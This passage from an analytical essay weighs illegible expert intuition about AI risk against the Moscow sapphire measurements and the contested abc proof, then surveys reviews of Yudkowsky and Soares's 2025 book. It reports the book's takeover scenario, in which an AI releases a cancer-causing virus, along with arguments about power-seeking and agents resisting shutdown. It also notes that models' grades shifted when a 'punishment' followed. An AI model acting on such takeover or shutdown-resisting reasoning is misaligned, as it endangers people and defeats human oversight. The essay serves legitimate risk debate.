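The reply is sound as far as it goes, and physics offers many examples. But thermodynamics grew out of extensive work on real engines by people who could check one another's measurements. A sceptic can take any proposed perpetual motion machine, follow the energy through it and find the step where the inventor has counted some of it twice. For many of Ngo's proposals, Yudkowsky could say that something similar must go wrong, but not always where. He drew this distinction himself, saying that he would speak differently if he had the certainty of thermodynamics.

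His defenders often cite Einstein, who reasoned from general principles to a theory of gravity with few observations to guide him. A commenter on Shimi's essay, drawing on remarks by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, noted that Einstein spent more than a year on the wrong approach and abandoned it partly because his calculations did not match the known orbit of Mercury. Shimi replied that the principles had still narrowed an enormous range of possible theories to a few. Both points seem correct. The commenter added that physicists get much of their data without effort, since they can immediately reject a theory in which objects fall away from each other, and that AI safety researchers lack this advantage.

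Researchers could still test whether the homework teaches anything. The shutdown exercise is specific enough to give to people who start with different views and have never worked with MIRI. Participants could forecast how particular AI systems will respond to correction, work through the designs, and then forecast again. If most of them moved toward Yudkowsky's view, that would show the exercises can transfer his intuition. That shift would justify more trust in the intuition only if the second forecasts were also more accurate than the first.

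## Sapphire measurements and the abc proof

Other experts besides Yudkowsky and Soares have reported an understanding that they struggled to put across in writing. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University claimed a measurement of sapphire that capable Western laboratories could not match. They eventually taught others to repeat it. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of the abc conjecture. Specialists still argue over it, and most do not accept it.

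### Why Western laboratories doubted the Moscow figure

A vibrating crystal rings like a bell until its energy leaks away. Its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly this happens. The vibration shrinks to about 37% of its starting size after Q/(π*f*) seconds, where *f* is the number of vibrations per second. The sapphire samples in this case vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the vibration takes about 53 minutes to fade that far in a crystal with a Q of 400 million, and less than seven minutes in one with a Q of 50 million.

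Vladimir Braginsky's team in Moscow reported Q values for sapphire of up to 400 million at room temperature. Physicists planning new detectors for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, wanted a mirror material with a very high Q, and the Russian figures made sapphire look like the best candidate. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

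Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, was studying gravitational-wave physicists at the time. He explains in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000) that the Western groups had some reason for doubt. Crystals vary, so the Russians might have had better ones. The Russians did not clear this up, and suggested that their samples might have come from military work. The Cold War had also left few personal ties between the two sides. Braginsky had an influential Western supporter, the Caltech theorist Kip Thorne, but he had also had a public dispute with a famous American experimentalist over an unrelated result, and some Americans still thought the dispute was unresolved.

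Other considerations favoured the Russians. A high Q for sapphire broke no law of physics. Mistakes in this experiment also tend to lower the measured Q, because energy can escape through friction or into leftover air, while almost nothing can keep a crystal ringing by accident. Low readings in the West were therefore to be expected whether the Russians were wrong or were right and the technique was difficult, so further failures could do little to decide the matter.

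### What the visits taught

In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Chekhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. Chekhov left behind a piece of sapphire that he thought could reach 100 million. The Glasgow group spent three weeks on it and tried twenty ways of hanging it, but got no reading above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his laboratory's notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said.

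Collins remarks that such a sequence would nearly disprove a claim about the paranormal, but the Glasgow physicists did not waver. In June 1999 Chekhov returned with another piece of sapphire, and after a week's work they measured a Q above 100 million. They got a similar result from a sample grown in America, which showed that the Russians' success had not depended on special crystals. By September a member of the Glasgow group had reportedly repeated the measurement at Stanford without a Russian present. An Australian group had also briefly mentioned replicating the measurement with a different kind of support.

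The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread, removes the air around it, sets it vibrating and then watches the vibration fade with a laser. The Glasgow group knew all this from the start. They changed the way they carried out almost every part of it:

| Part of the experiment | Glasgow before the visits | Chekhov's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Thread holding the crystal | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk |
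| Grease on the thread | A laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from his own skin |
| Length of the suspension | Similar to a full-scale detector's | As short as possible |
| Pumping out air before a run | About 2.5 hours | About half that, except for final runs |
| Getting the same reading several times | Tempted to accept it after a morning | Kept making tiny changes for days |

The Moscow physicists had published some of this. In a 1985 book they wrote that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, and they printed a diagram with a very short suspension. But a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic, and the right amount of pork fat can't be put into words. One Glasgow physicist judged it by the band of grease that a thread left on the crystal. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow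 group copied him, using the skin behind their ears, and found that only some people's skin produced suitable grease.

The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the term "tacit knowledge" for what scientists know but do not put into words. Collins defines it as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot pass on, or have not passed on, in formulas, diagrams or written instructions. He divides it into five kinds:

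- With **concealed knowledge**, experts keep tricks to themselves, or journals give them too little space to explain.
- With **mismatched salience**, experts do not realise what a newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer does not know what to ask.
- **Ostensive knowledge** is easy to show but hard to describe, like the right band of grease.
- With **unrecognised knowledge**, experts do something important without noticing that it matters, and visitors pick up the habit.
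- **Uncognizable knowledge** resembles a native speaker's grasp of grammar, which people acquire by immersion and cannot explain.

Concealed knowledge includes what people withhold deliberately. An illegible intuition about AI could belong to any of the other kinds, and the remedy depends on which kind it is. If the problem is mismatched salience, a long conversation may be enough, because the listener eventually learns what to ask. If experts do not recognise what they are doing, even the right question will not help, so someone has to watch them work.

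The Glasgow physicists came to believe the result before they could reproduce it. The group's leader told Collins that he knew within a week of working beside Chekhov that he could trust him. He had a better reason than personal liking, because Chekhov's predictions gave small tests of the understanding that he could not write down. Chekhov would say that one change to the apparatus would improve the reading and another would spoil it, and both predictions came true in front of the people who doubted the larger claim.

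The episode doesn't show that personal trust is generally reliable, since Collins chose a case that ended in successful replication. But he found that trust helped, because people trying to replicate a difficult result have to keep going through failure, and they will do so only if they think success is possible. He therefore recommended that experimenters publish how hard their work had been, for example by reporting how many months and attempts the first success took and how many attempts a new sample usually needs. A newcomer who fails ten times can then judge whether that is unusual.

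### The disputed step in the abc proof

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. As given in Morph Labs' *The abc conjecture almost always*, it states that for any ε > 0, only finitely many such triples have rad(*abc*) smaller than *c* to the power 1 − ε. Here rad(*abc*) is the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 8 + 9 = 17, it is 2 × 3 × 17 = 102, well above 17. An unusual case is 3 + 125 = 128, where it is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, well below 128.

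Mochizuki, a professor at Kyoto University who had entered Princeton at 16, was already highly regarded in number theory when he put four papers, about 600 pages in all, on his website in 2012. In them he set out what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory and claimed that it implied the abc conjecture. According to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020), his reputation led many mathematicians to assume that the proof was sound and that they only needed to catch up. They held workshops in 2015 and 2016, which Mochizuki declined to attend, and did not reach an understanding.

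Mochizuki has since given a simplified picture of the central idea in *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026). He takes two copies of a number system and matches each number *x* in one copy with its power *x*ᴺ in the other. The matching respects multiplication, because (*xy*)ᴺ equals *x*ᴺ*y*ᴺ, but it does not respect addition. It also multiplies a number's height, which is the logarithm of its size, by N, because the logarithm of *x*ᴺ is N times the logarithm of *x*.

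Mochizuki claims to have built a common setting where one can describe both copies at once, with a small, controlled blur. If, in this setting, a height *h* and N times that height agree up to a blur of size E, then N*h* is at most *h* + E, so *h* is at most E/(N − 1). The proof needs an upper bound of this kind on heights.

Theorem 3.11 of the third paper describes the common setting, and Corollary 3.12 makes the comparison. In 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt, went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki and concluded that the corollary did not follow. They thought the copies were redundant and could be treated as the same object, and that the blur would then have to be large enough to absorb the whole factor of N for everything to match up. If E is as large as (N − 1)*h*, the limit on *h* is just *h* itself, which is true of any number.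 The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs* reported the objection as a "serious, unfixable gap".

Mochizuki replied in an open letter that the gap came from Scholze and Stix's attempts to simplify his work. He returned to the charge of redundancy in a long essay, *Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory*. In one of his comparisons, the two endpoints of a line segment look exactly alike, but treating them as the same point turns the segment into a loop. The comparison shows that treating similar objects as identical can destroy an argument, but whether Scholze and Stix did so depends on whether the proof uses the difference between the copies.

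In April 2020 Kyoto University announced that a journal published by its own mathematics institute had accepted the papers. Mochizuki was the journal's editor-in-chief, although the other editors said he had taken no part in the decision. The head of the team that examined the proof said it contained new notions that were hard to understand. Scholze told reporters that his view was "unchanged". The papers appeared in 2021 with the disputed step still in place. Outsiders can normally take a journal's acceptance as evidence that independent experts have checked a proof, but here the editors were Mochizuki's colleagues, and they had not persuaded the best-known critics.

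A few other mathematicians have worked with the theory. Kirti Joshi took a position that neither side shared. In *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III* (2024), he wrote that Mochizuki's proof of the corollary appeared incomplete because it relied on several distinct copies whose existence Mochizuki had not established, and he proposed a way to supply them. *The inter-universal Teichmüller theory and new Diophantine results over rational numbers. II* (2025) uses Mochizuki's theory to derive new results about equations in whole numbers. Such work shows that others can use the theory, but it is not an independent check if it assumes the disputed corollary.

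### Computer checking and the position in 2026

Mathematicians can now use a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The most popular is Lean. Its kernel, a small part of the program, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and from steps already accepted. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem that Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck". Mathematicians can't personally check every result they depend on, so they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust.

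A machine check settled an earlier dispute over a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that nobody can stack spheres more tightly than grocers stack oranges. After four years of work, twelve referees said they were 99% sure of it, according to *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, an article in the Spanish technology magazine Xataka. Hales then led a project to check the proof by machine, and finished it in 2014.

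In 2020 Scholze challenged users of Lean, a proof assistant, to check a theorem that he had proved with Dustin Clausen and was not entirely sure of. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led the team that finished the check in July 2022. Fumiharu Kato, a mathematician at Japan's online ZEN University, was struck by this and recruited Commelin and Topaz to examine Mochizuki's theory. They called the effort LANA and began preparing in 2023, but kept it secret until 31 March 2026.

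The other core members were Kiran Kedlaya, an American number theorist who had attended a 2015 workshop on the theory, and Yuichiro Hoshi, who works at Mochizuki's institute. Hoshi spent more than a year explaining the theory to the others, concentrating on how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), he wrote that many of them still felt there was "some insurmountable wall" at this step, and blamed his own shortcomings. In the same document, Topaz said that the team had repeatedly arrived at the same point from several directions. They could now state it precisely enough to write in Lean, but could not get past it.

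Kedlaya thought the inconsistency that Scholze and Stix seemed to have found came from a miscommunication, and he considered the proof's status unresolved. He is a useful witness because he did not accept the critics' argument and gave the theory years of attention. He had also promised to use his standing to promote the proof if the project reached a positive conclusion, but he did not announce that it had.

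In an interim report published on 17 July, the team suspended judgement on whether Mochizuki has proved the conjecture, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). They could not rule out a gap, or tell whether the trouble lay in the proof or in their own understanding. They found that the original papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of the same quantity must agree, or how to match one of several possible outputs with the input data.

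Mochizuki is writing his own Lean code with Hoshi and others. He considers the logic of the disputed step simple and wants to use Lean mainly to communicate it. He says that when he tells mathematicians the logic is elementary, they find it inconceivable that so much could follow from so little. He says they won't study the papers without some assurance that the theory is correct, which he thinks they can get only by studying the papers. In April 2026 he wrote that his code had recorded the logic of the final part in a way that nobody could deny, but that it was still skeletal and not yet fit for public release.

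Even a finished version of this code would need careful reading, because Lean verifies that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. If the file assumes the disputed comparison or builds it into a definition, Lean will accept the code without testing that comparison. Topaz stressed that only human mathematicians can judge whether a formal statement correctly expresses the intended mathematics.

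Mathematicians can now check proofs quickly by computer. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof within a day. Alpöge said that he had not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

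Alpöge's case shows that checking a result is separate from understanding it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Nobody had to trust Alpöge's intuition or Claude's. If Mochizuki released a complete proof in Lean, his critics would have to accept it even if they still found his papers unreadable.

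The lack of such a proof counts against Mochizuki a little more as formal proofs become easier to write. But his theory is harder to formalize than Fermat's Last Theorem, because experts already agreed on how the proof of that theorem worked, whereas LANA's members must first agree on what his argument is. They are also still building the Lean library for anabelian geometry, the branch of number theory that his theory draws on.

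Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, an article in the German science magazine, reports that most of the field regards the conjecture as open and the theory as flawed, and that hardly any expert would talk about it. An outsider can use LANA's experience to make a rough estimate of the chance that the proof is right. Suppose that the proof is as likely to be right as wrong, and that a willing team with a good teacher would still be stuck after 18 months 20% of the time if it is right and 95% of the time if it is wrong. Being stuck then lowers the chance that the proof is right from 50% to about 17%. If a correct proof would leave such a team stuck 60% of the time, the chance falls only to 39%. The estimate depends mostly on how hard the theory would be to learn if it were true, which is the information Collins wanted scientists to publish.

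### Comparable checks for an intuition about AI

In the sapphire case, understanding spread to people who no longer needed the Russians. Mochizuki's theory has some expert defenders, but Hoshi, who tried hardest to teach it to LANA, works at the same institute as Mochizuki. Someone who came to share MIRI's view of AI while working at MIRI is in a similar position. Better evidence would come from people who learned the intuition elsewhere and could apply it to new cases without help. For example, a teacher and a former student could separately read plans for 20 experiments on existing AI models and predict where the model's safety training will fail. If their answers agree, the student has learned something, but only accurate predictions would show that what the student learned is true.

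The person with the intuition could also follow Collins's advice and report how hard the intuition is to acquire, by saying how many people have tried, how long they worked at it, how many succeeded by some stated measure, and what became of those who gave up. Without this record, an outsider who hears that a sceptic has not done enough homework can't tell whether another month of study would help.

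In the abc dispute, it is unusually clear where people get stuck. Critics objected to one step in 2018, and a new team with a sympathetic teacher stopped at the same step eight years later. This does not prove that the step is wrong, since the hardest part of a correct proof will also stop many readers, but it gives both sides a specific step to work on.

Researchers could look for such a point in an argument about AI by asking readers who have not discussed the argument with one another to mark the first sentence they cannot accept. If most readers mark the same sentence, the author knows which step needs a better argument. If the marks are scattered, the readers may lack some shared background or the argument may be unclear throughout. When someone has an intuition they cannot set out in steps, readers have nothing to mark. The person would have to write down at least a rough version and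 accept that objections to it are worth answering.

The sapphire case also had an instrument whose readings both sides accepted and which rarely errs in the claimant's favour. For an intuition about AI, the nearest substitute is the kind of advance prediction Ngo asked Yudkowsky for. A useful one would be that a particular way of training a model to accept correction will fail under a particular change, when most researchers expect it to keep working. A prediction that new models will be more capable than old ones would not be enough, because people with mistaken intuitions would get it right too.

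Soares compared MIRI's research to Faraday's notebooks, but other people could see what Faraday's skill produced, as they could with the Moscow physicists. A researcher with an inarticulate intuition about AI could spend a week in a sceptical engineer's laboratory, as Chekhov did in Glasgow, and predict which changes to a model will make it behave worse. A run of successes would justify some trust in the researcher's claims, though more in those about the next version of the model than in those about a system able to overpower its makers, because the Glasgow crystals were the same kind as the Moscow ones.

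A proof assistant could help with arguments about idealised agents. If a researcher proved in Lean that any agent with certain properties will resist being switched off, sceptics would have to accept that the conclusion follows from those properties. As with Yudkowsky's shutdown exercise, they could still deny that trained AI systems will resemble such agents.

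## The 2025 book and the demand for a complete public case

In spring 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter whether there was a canonical source for the argument that AGI will bring ruin, preferably one with explicit premises and a conclusion. An argument in that form would have given critics a step they could point to and examine, which is what LANA's members wanted from Mochizuki.

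Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that people's actual reason for expecting ruin "isn't a crisp deductive argument". He said they have adjusted their beliefs in response to many lines of evidence, and that the observations that influenced them most vary from person to person and can be hard to draw out. He still suggested an essay by Yudkowsky as a starting point, so that people could say which premises they wanted to discuss.

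Yudkowsky and Chalmers also discussed the request directly, but Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, thought they had partly talked past each other. Chalmers said he saw many relevant considerations but no clear central chain of reasoning, and he eventually proposed his own formulation.

Bensinger's account of how people come to believe things is probably accurate, but people can still show their evidence. Someone who has moved from 10% to 95% has gone from odds of 1:9 to 19:1, so their evidence has a combined likelihood ratio of 171. They could list the main observations with a rough ratio for each, and readers could dispute the large ones. Without the list, a reader cannot tell whether the 171 came from one powerful consideration or from thirty weak ones that all depend on the same assumption. Carlsmith's report sets out its main argument as six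 premises with a probability for each, which is roughly the form Chalmers wanted, but Soares thought dividing the case into steps had lowered Carlsmith's estimate.

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not act on estimates of AI catastrophe whose grounds citizens cannot assess. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, their essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, argues that such probabilities present speculation as measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late, but pointed out that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about an alien invasion.

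An essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil advised governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. Aryeh Englander, a reader, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make matters worse, as the essay had said some policies would. Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus defended the use of probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), arguing that a record of forecasts shows who has been accurate about AI progress.

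Both objections have force, but neither answers the point about citizens. A forecaster's record of predicting next year's models is weak evidence about their forecasts of extinction, and people who must bear the burdens of a policy can reasonably ask for the reasons behind the number. An argument with a withheld step does not give them those reasons, even if its conclusion is right.

### The book and its supplement

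MIRI posted a free general statement of its case, *The Problem*, in February 2025. That September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each chapter ends with a QR code that links to an online supplement. In *Resources for Introduction*, they say that they wrote the book "to stand on its own and to cover the entire core argument", and that the supplement adds background and details that were not essential.

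If that is accurate, no essential step is secret, so a reader who finds one missing should suspect a lack of space or a weakness in the argument before suspecting that something was withheld.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, where he reproduced a summary by the reviewer Peter Wildeford. In outline, the steps are:

- AI will eventually surpass people at everything, as it already has at chess and Go.
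- Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and do not know how to give them reliable values.
- Systems that become generally competent will develop goals of their own, and these will not match what people want.
- Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power and resources, and to treat humanity as a competitor and a threat.
- People have to get the AI's values right at the first attempt, because failure would leave nobody to try again.

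Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with current or foreseeable methods would almost certainly cause human extinction. They want a verified global halt to large-scale AI development, or at least the means to impose one later. They suggest that international monitoring might begin when someone holds more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, which would be over $200,000 of equipment at about $30,000 per chip.

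### Details that nobody can predict

The middle part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable does this by designing and releasing a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to the AI for cures.

In *Resources for Part II*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways. They warn readers not to fixate on one narrative, since a story can be plausible at every turn and still be very unlikely as a whole. A story with ten independent turns, each 70% likely, comes true less than 3% of the time.

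They also say it is a hard call whether one AI or many would end up dominant. In the book they say they could have written about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to change strategy, and that all such stories end the same way.

Here the authors are saying they cannot know how catastrophe would happen. Someone playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without being able to name a single move that will beat them. The prediction rests on the difference in ability, which they can examine. Piper found this the strongest part of the book and supported it with her experience as a parent. Young children who try to deceive their parents do not realise how much gives them away, such as superglue on the floor and all over a five-year-old's hands. They cannot trap an adult in a room because they do not know what that would take.

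Yudkowsky made a different sort of claim in 2021, when he said he had a particular pivotal act in mind but would not name it. A reviewer cleared to hear that idea could have reported on it, but nobody can inspect the plan of an AI that does not exist. Outsiders should therefore neither suspect the authors of hiding such a plan nor credit them with having one.

They also seem willing to outline possible methods of attack. Besides the virus, the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 6* discusses technologies that an advanced AI might realistically develop. They published these illustrations despite any fear of giving someone ideas, though such fear could still have limited the detail.

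Even a sincere "we cannot know how" makes the argument harder to test. If every route leads to extinction, few events along the way would count against the prediction. In *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours lists *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an article by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among the main critiques. The chess prediction is easier to test, because anyone who doubts it can play another game.

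### Fast takeoff and the single attempt

Clara Collier's review in Asterisk focused on fast takeoff, the idea that AI will go rapidly from below human ability to far above it at most intellectual tasks. She found two sentences about it in the book's introduction and no defence of it anywhere. She thought the argument depended on it, because slower progress would let people learn from each system before they faced the next. Responding to an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky said he did not believe his case required fast takeoff, but Collier disagreed and kept the criticism.

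Collier wrote that fast takeoff plays a major role in the story of Sable. Harms replied that the story deliberately features an AI that cannot improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only well after taking power. In a LessWrong discussion of the Asterisk review, a commenter cited page 135, where Sable considers improving itself but decides that it cannot yet, because it has not solved its own alignment problem. Readers can check this point in the book, and judging by page 135, Collier was at least partly wrong.

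Whether gradual progress would give people more than one attempt is a harder question. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Bensinger imagined a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The general's behaviour while his army is too small to win is little evidence of what he will do once it is large enough. Harms compared the problem to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers would have learned a great deal from earlier space missions, but they would still have only one real chance to deflect it.

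Both analogies show why gradual progress would not provide a second attempt at controlling an AI that can already take over. They do not address Christiano's 2022 point that people could learn useful things from weaker systems first. Replying in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a commenter, apparently Collier, suggested that the real disagreement was about whether gradual progress means more than one attempt. The commenter added that the book would not present a strong case even to someone who fully agreed with its conclusions.

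An undisclosed premise could fill the gap Collier identified, since someone who knew how an AI could rapidly improve itself would have an obvious reason not to publish the mechanism. But Bensinger said the book covers the subject briefly because its authors thought such developments plausible but far from certain, and because they did not change the core issue. He wrote, "The book isn't trying to hide its arguments." Readers who accept this have no reason to imagine a secret mechanism, though anyone who thinks the argument needs fast takeoff should count the omission against it.

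Bensinger also offered public evidence. In 2018 Christiano, who did much to popularise the idea of gradual takeoff, put the probability of a hard takeoff at 30%. In 2022 he said he might move to 50% if he lost his bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, and he then lost it. This supports taking a sudden jump seriously, but falls well short of justifying near-certainty.

### Whether weaker AI could help

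The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, reviewed the book on X. He thought it skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use vast amounts of AI labour to align the next, slightly stronger systems, and then use those to align their successors.

Bensinger's reply partly paraphrased the view of an unnamed MIRI colleague he had spoken with. The colleague thought that people working with AI that is not yet superhuman would make basically no progress on alignment during a race. In the colleague's view, researchers today mostly find shallow patches for particular kinds of misbehaviour, and a deeper understanding would probably take a lot of intelligence. An AI smart enough to supply it would probably also be smart enough to notice that its own preferences differ from what people want.

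Collier had written that the authors' argument treats present research as irrelevant to superintelligence. Bensinger and Harms both said that the authors consider it relevant but insufficient. MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so confident that it will be insufficient, even with help from advanced AI and extra time gained through other precautions. He said he still did not see the case for that.

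The authors' extreme confidence depends heavily on this step, and withheld material might bear on it. MIRI has never published what it tried in its failed research programme of 2017 to 2020. If the record showed that many different approaches had failed for the same reason, outsiders would have better grounds for expecting others to fail. If it showed one speculative idea that the team carried out badly, outsiders would learn little. Bensinger did not appeal to this record, so readers have no reason to assume that it would help him. Yet a claim that a problem is too hard for the people working on it is easier to assess when those who have tried publish their failures.

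### Goals, timing and the title

Piper identified three premises that the authors argue at length and two that they barely argue. One of the neglected premises is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. She thought most intelligent disagreement with the authors was about this premise. Many people expect something like a much better ChatGPT, which would answer questions brilliantly without wanting anything beyond that.

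Changing Lanes' *Book Review* made a similar complaint, that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. When the review's author reposted it, he added a newer result from Anthropic as a possible sign that this is starting to happen. Researchers asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author, and 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would.

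A consequence outside the task evidently affected the models' grades. But a model trained on human writing might reproduce people's reluctance to get someone punished, and a preference for sparing others is not an alien goal. The experiment is even weaker evidence about plans that last for months.

This gap is the one most like the difficulty of 2021, when Yudkowsky could not get Ngo to see why general competence brings goal pursuit with it. A full answer might be hazardous, as with the questions readers asked about the 2022 post, so a withheld explanation is at least conceivable here. Piper's experience suggests a more ordinary cause. When an important step was missing from the book, she had to look for it in the online notes, and she reported that it was usually there. She added that even fewer people will read the notes than will finish the book.

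In an online dispute about a related essay, MIRI's priorities explained part of another gap. The essay illustrated the danger by observing that many different AIs could pass the same test, so developers would not know which one they had. A critic objected that neural networks strongly favour simple solutions, and said the argument needs to explain whether the simplest solution that fits the training data is one people would want. The critic agreed that the danger was real and had given MIRI $1,000.

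A MIRI employee replied that nobody knows how to choose training data that would pin down the right goals. The employee had studied some machine learning but thought persuading policymakers was a better use of time than studying more. Neither person suggested that the missing explanation was dangerous.

Piper thought the book neglected a second premise, that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. She thought the weakest part of the book was the possibility of a company stumbling into superintelligence overnight. A withheld argument would fit this gap well, because someone who knew of a short, cheap route to AGI would have reason both to demand an immediate halt and to keep the explanation secret. But the book's defenders rely on public arguments. Harms pointed out that warning signs already exist and have not changed what most developers do. Bensinger asked what future test result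 would persuade the optimists, and how much time governments would then have if they had not prepared.

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris was fairly sympathetic to the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's. But he thought the authors often slid from that to the unqualified claim in the title, and that both arguments he could find for doing so relied on dubious steps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a favourable *Book Review*, also spelled out the missing qualifications and added a "probably" before "dies".

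The argument for the book's title leaves open whether people will improve their methods in time, and no secret about AI would settle that. Bensinger's evidence on this question is public. He described companies that connect their strongest AIs to the internet as fast as they can, and that make safety promises and withdraw them when they become inconvenient. This makes carelessness likely, but it does not support near-certainty that every developer will keep using inadequate methods.

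Transformer's *Book Review* found no compelling account of why superior minds would wipe out weaker ones when humans have spared monkeys. Yudkowsky and Soares do respond to several arguments that an AI might keep people alive, for example as trading partners or pets. Collier observed that critics had made all these objections by 2008, and readers can judge the responses without technical knowledge.

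### How far the public case stands alone

A defender of the authors can answer worries about secrecy by pointing to the book. If its public case is sufficient, outsiders can ignore whatever MIRI keeps private; otherwise, the authors are asking outsiders to defer to them. The reviews give some evidence about whether the case is sufficient, though some are more useful than others. *IABIED Book Review*, which sets the main arguments beside the objections, complains that many journalists either covered the core arguments lightly or attacked weak versions of them.

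Few of the better-informed reviewers ended up as confident as the authors. Before reading the book, Piper was uncertain whether anyone could shape an AI's wants so that it would not kill people, and she remained so afterwards. MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%. He was disappointed partly because he had seen the book as the authors' chance to give the strongest version of their arguments. In December 2025, Kraus (2025) reached the conclusion stated in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

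Some sympathetic readers also thought that the book alone could not justify the authors' confidence. One suggested that the introduction should have warned that the book could not fully explain why the authors were almost certain. This reader thought that even an expert who had put the claim in the title below 90% should not move above 90% after reading the book. Another found the counterarguments unpersuasive, but often because of arguments that the book left out or treated too briefly. This second reader wanted a more advanced sequel that would explain, for example, why training on a great deal of human writing does not give AI human values.

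The defender's answer overlooks the possibility that the missing arguments may be public but somewhere else. Collier told readers who wanted the real argument to go to Yudkowsky's old blog posts. A case spread across a book, its supplement and two decades of essays would not break the rule Narayanan and Kapoor proposed, because citizens could in principle assess it. In practice hardly anyone will, and Chalmers had asked for a canonical source partly to avoid such a search.

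*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which appears to have been posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026, suggests that demand for a complete public case continued after the book. The reviewer had expected a detailed account of how modern AI works, why advanced versions could threaten humanity and why current safety efforts are likely to fail, but did not find one.

Reading everything would not resolve the disagreement either. Christiano and MacAskill have followed the debate for years and still disagree widely with Yudkowsky. They seem to differ over how much weight to give considerations that all three have seen. An outsider who adopts Yudkowsky's near-certainty is therefore deferring to his judgement, even if MIRI is withholding nothing relevant.

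Governments may not need that certainty. Bensinger compared the situation to a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, which nobody would let their family board. He told Shlegeris that MIRI cared overwhelmingly more about agreement that AI companies are reckless and that governments need to get involved than about whether the risk was 20–50% or much higher. On that view, the public case only has to establish a substantial risk, and most of the informed critics already accept that there is one.

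MacAskill replied that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin, and that the size of the risk affects the choice of remedy. Suppose a set of modest measures would remove a third of the risk. If the risk is 9%, they reduce it to 6%, and attempting a global ban may seem a poor use of effort. If it is 95%, they reduce it only to about 63%, and only something like a ban would be enough. Shlegeris likewise thought it fair to judge the book by the strong claim its authors chose to emphasise.

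The two sides were closer on what to do first. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill said that the option of slowing AI development later would be extremely valuable, and denied that he opposed government monitoring of computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares regard such preparation as inadequate but worthwhile. People who put the risk anywhere from a few per cent to near-certainty support this policy, so it comes close to the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor recommended. Its cost is still disputed. Collier reported that mainstream safety organisations think the book's chip rules would "tank the global economy", while Harms answered that most people would not notice them.

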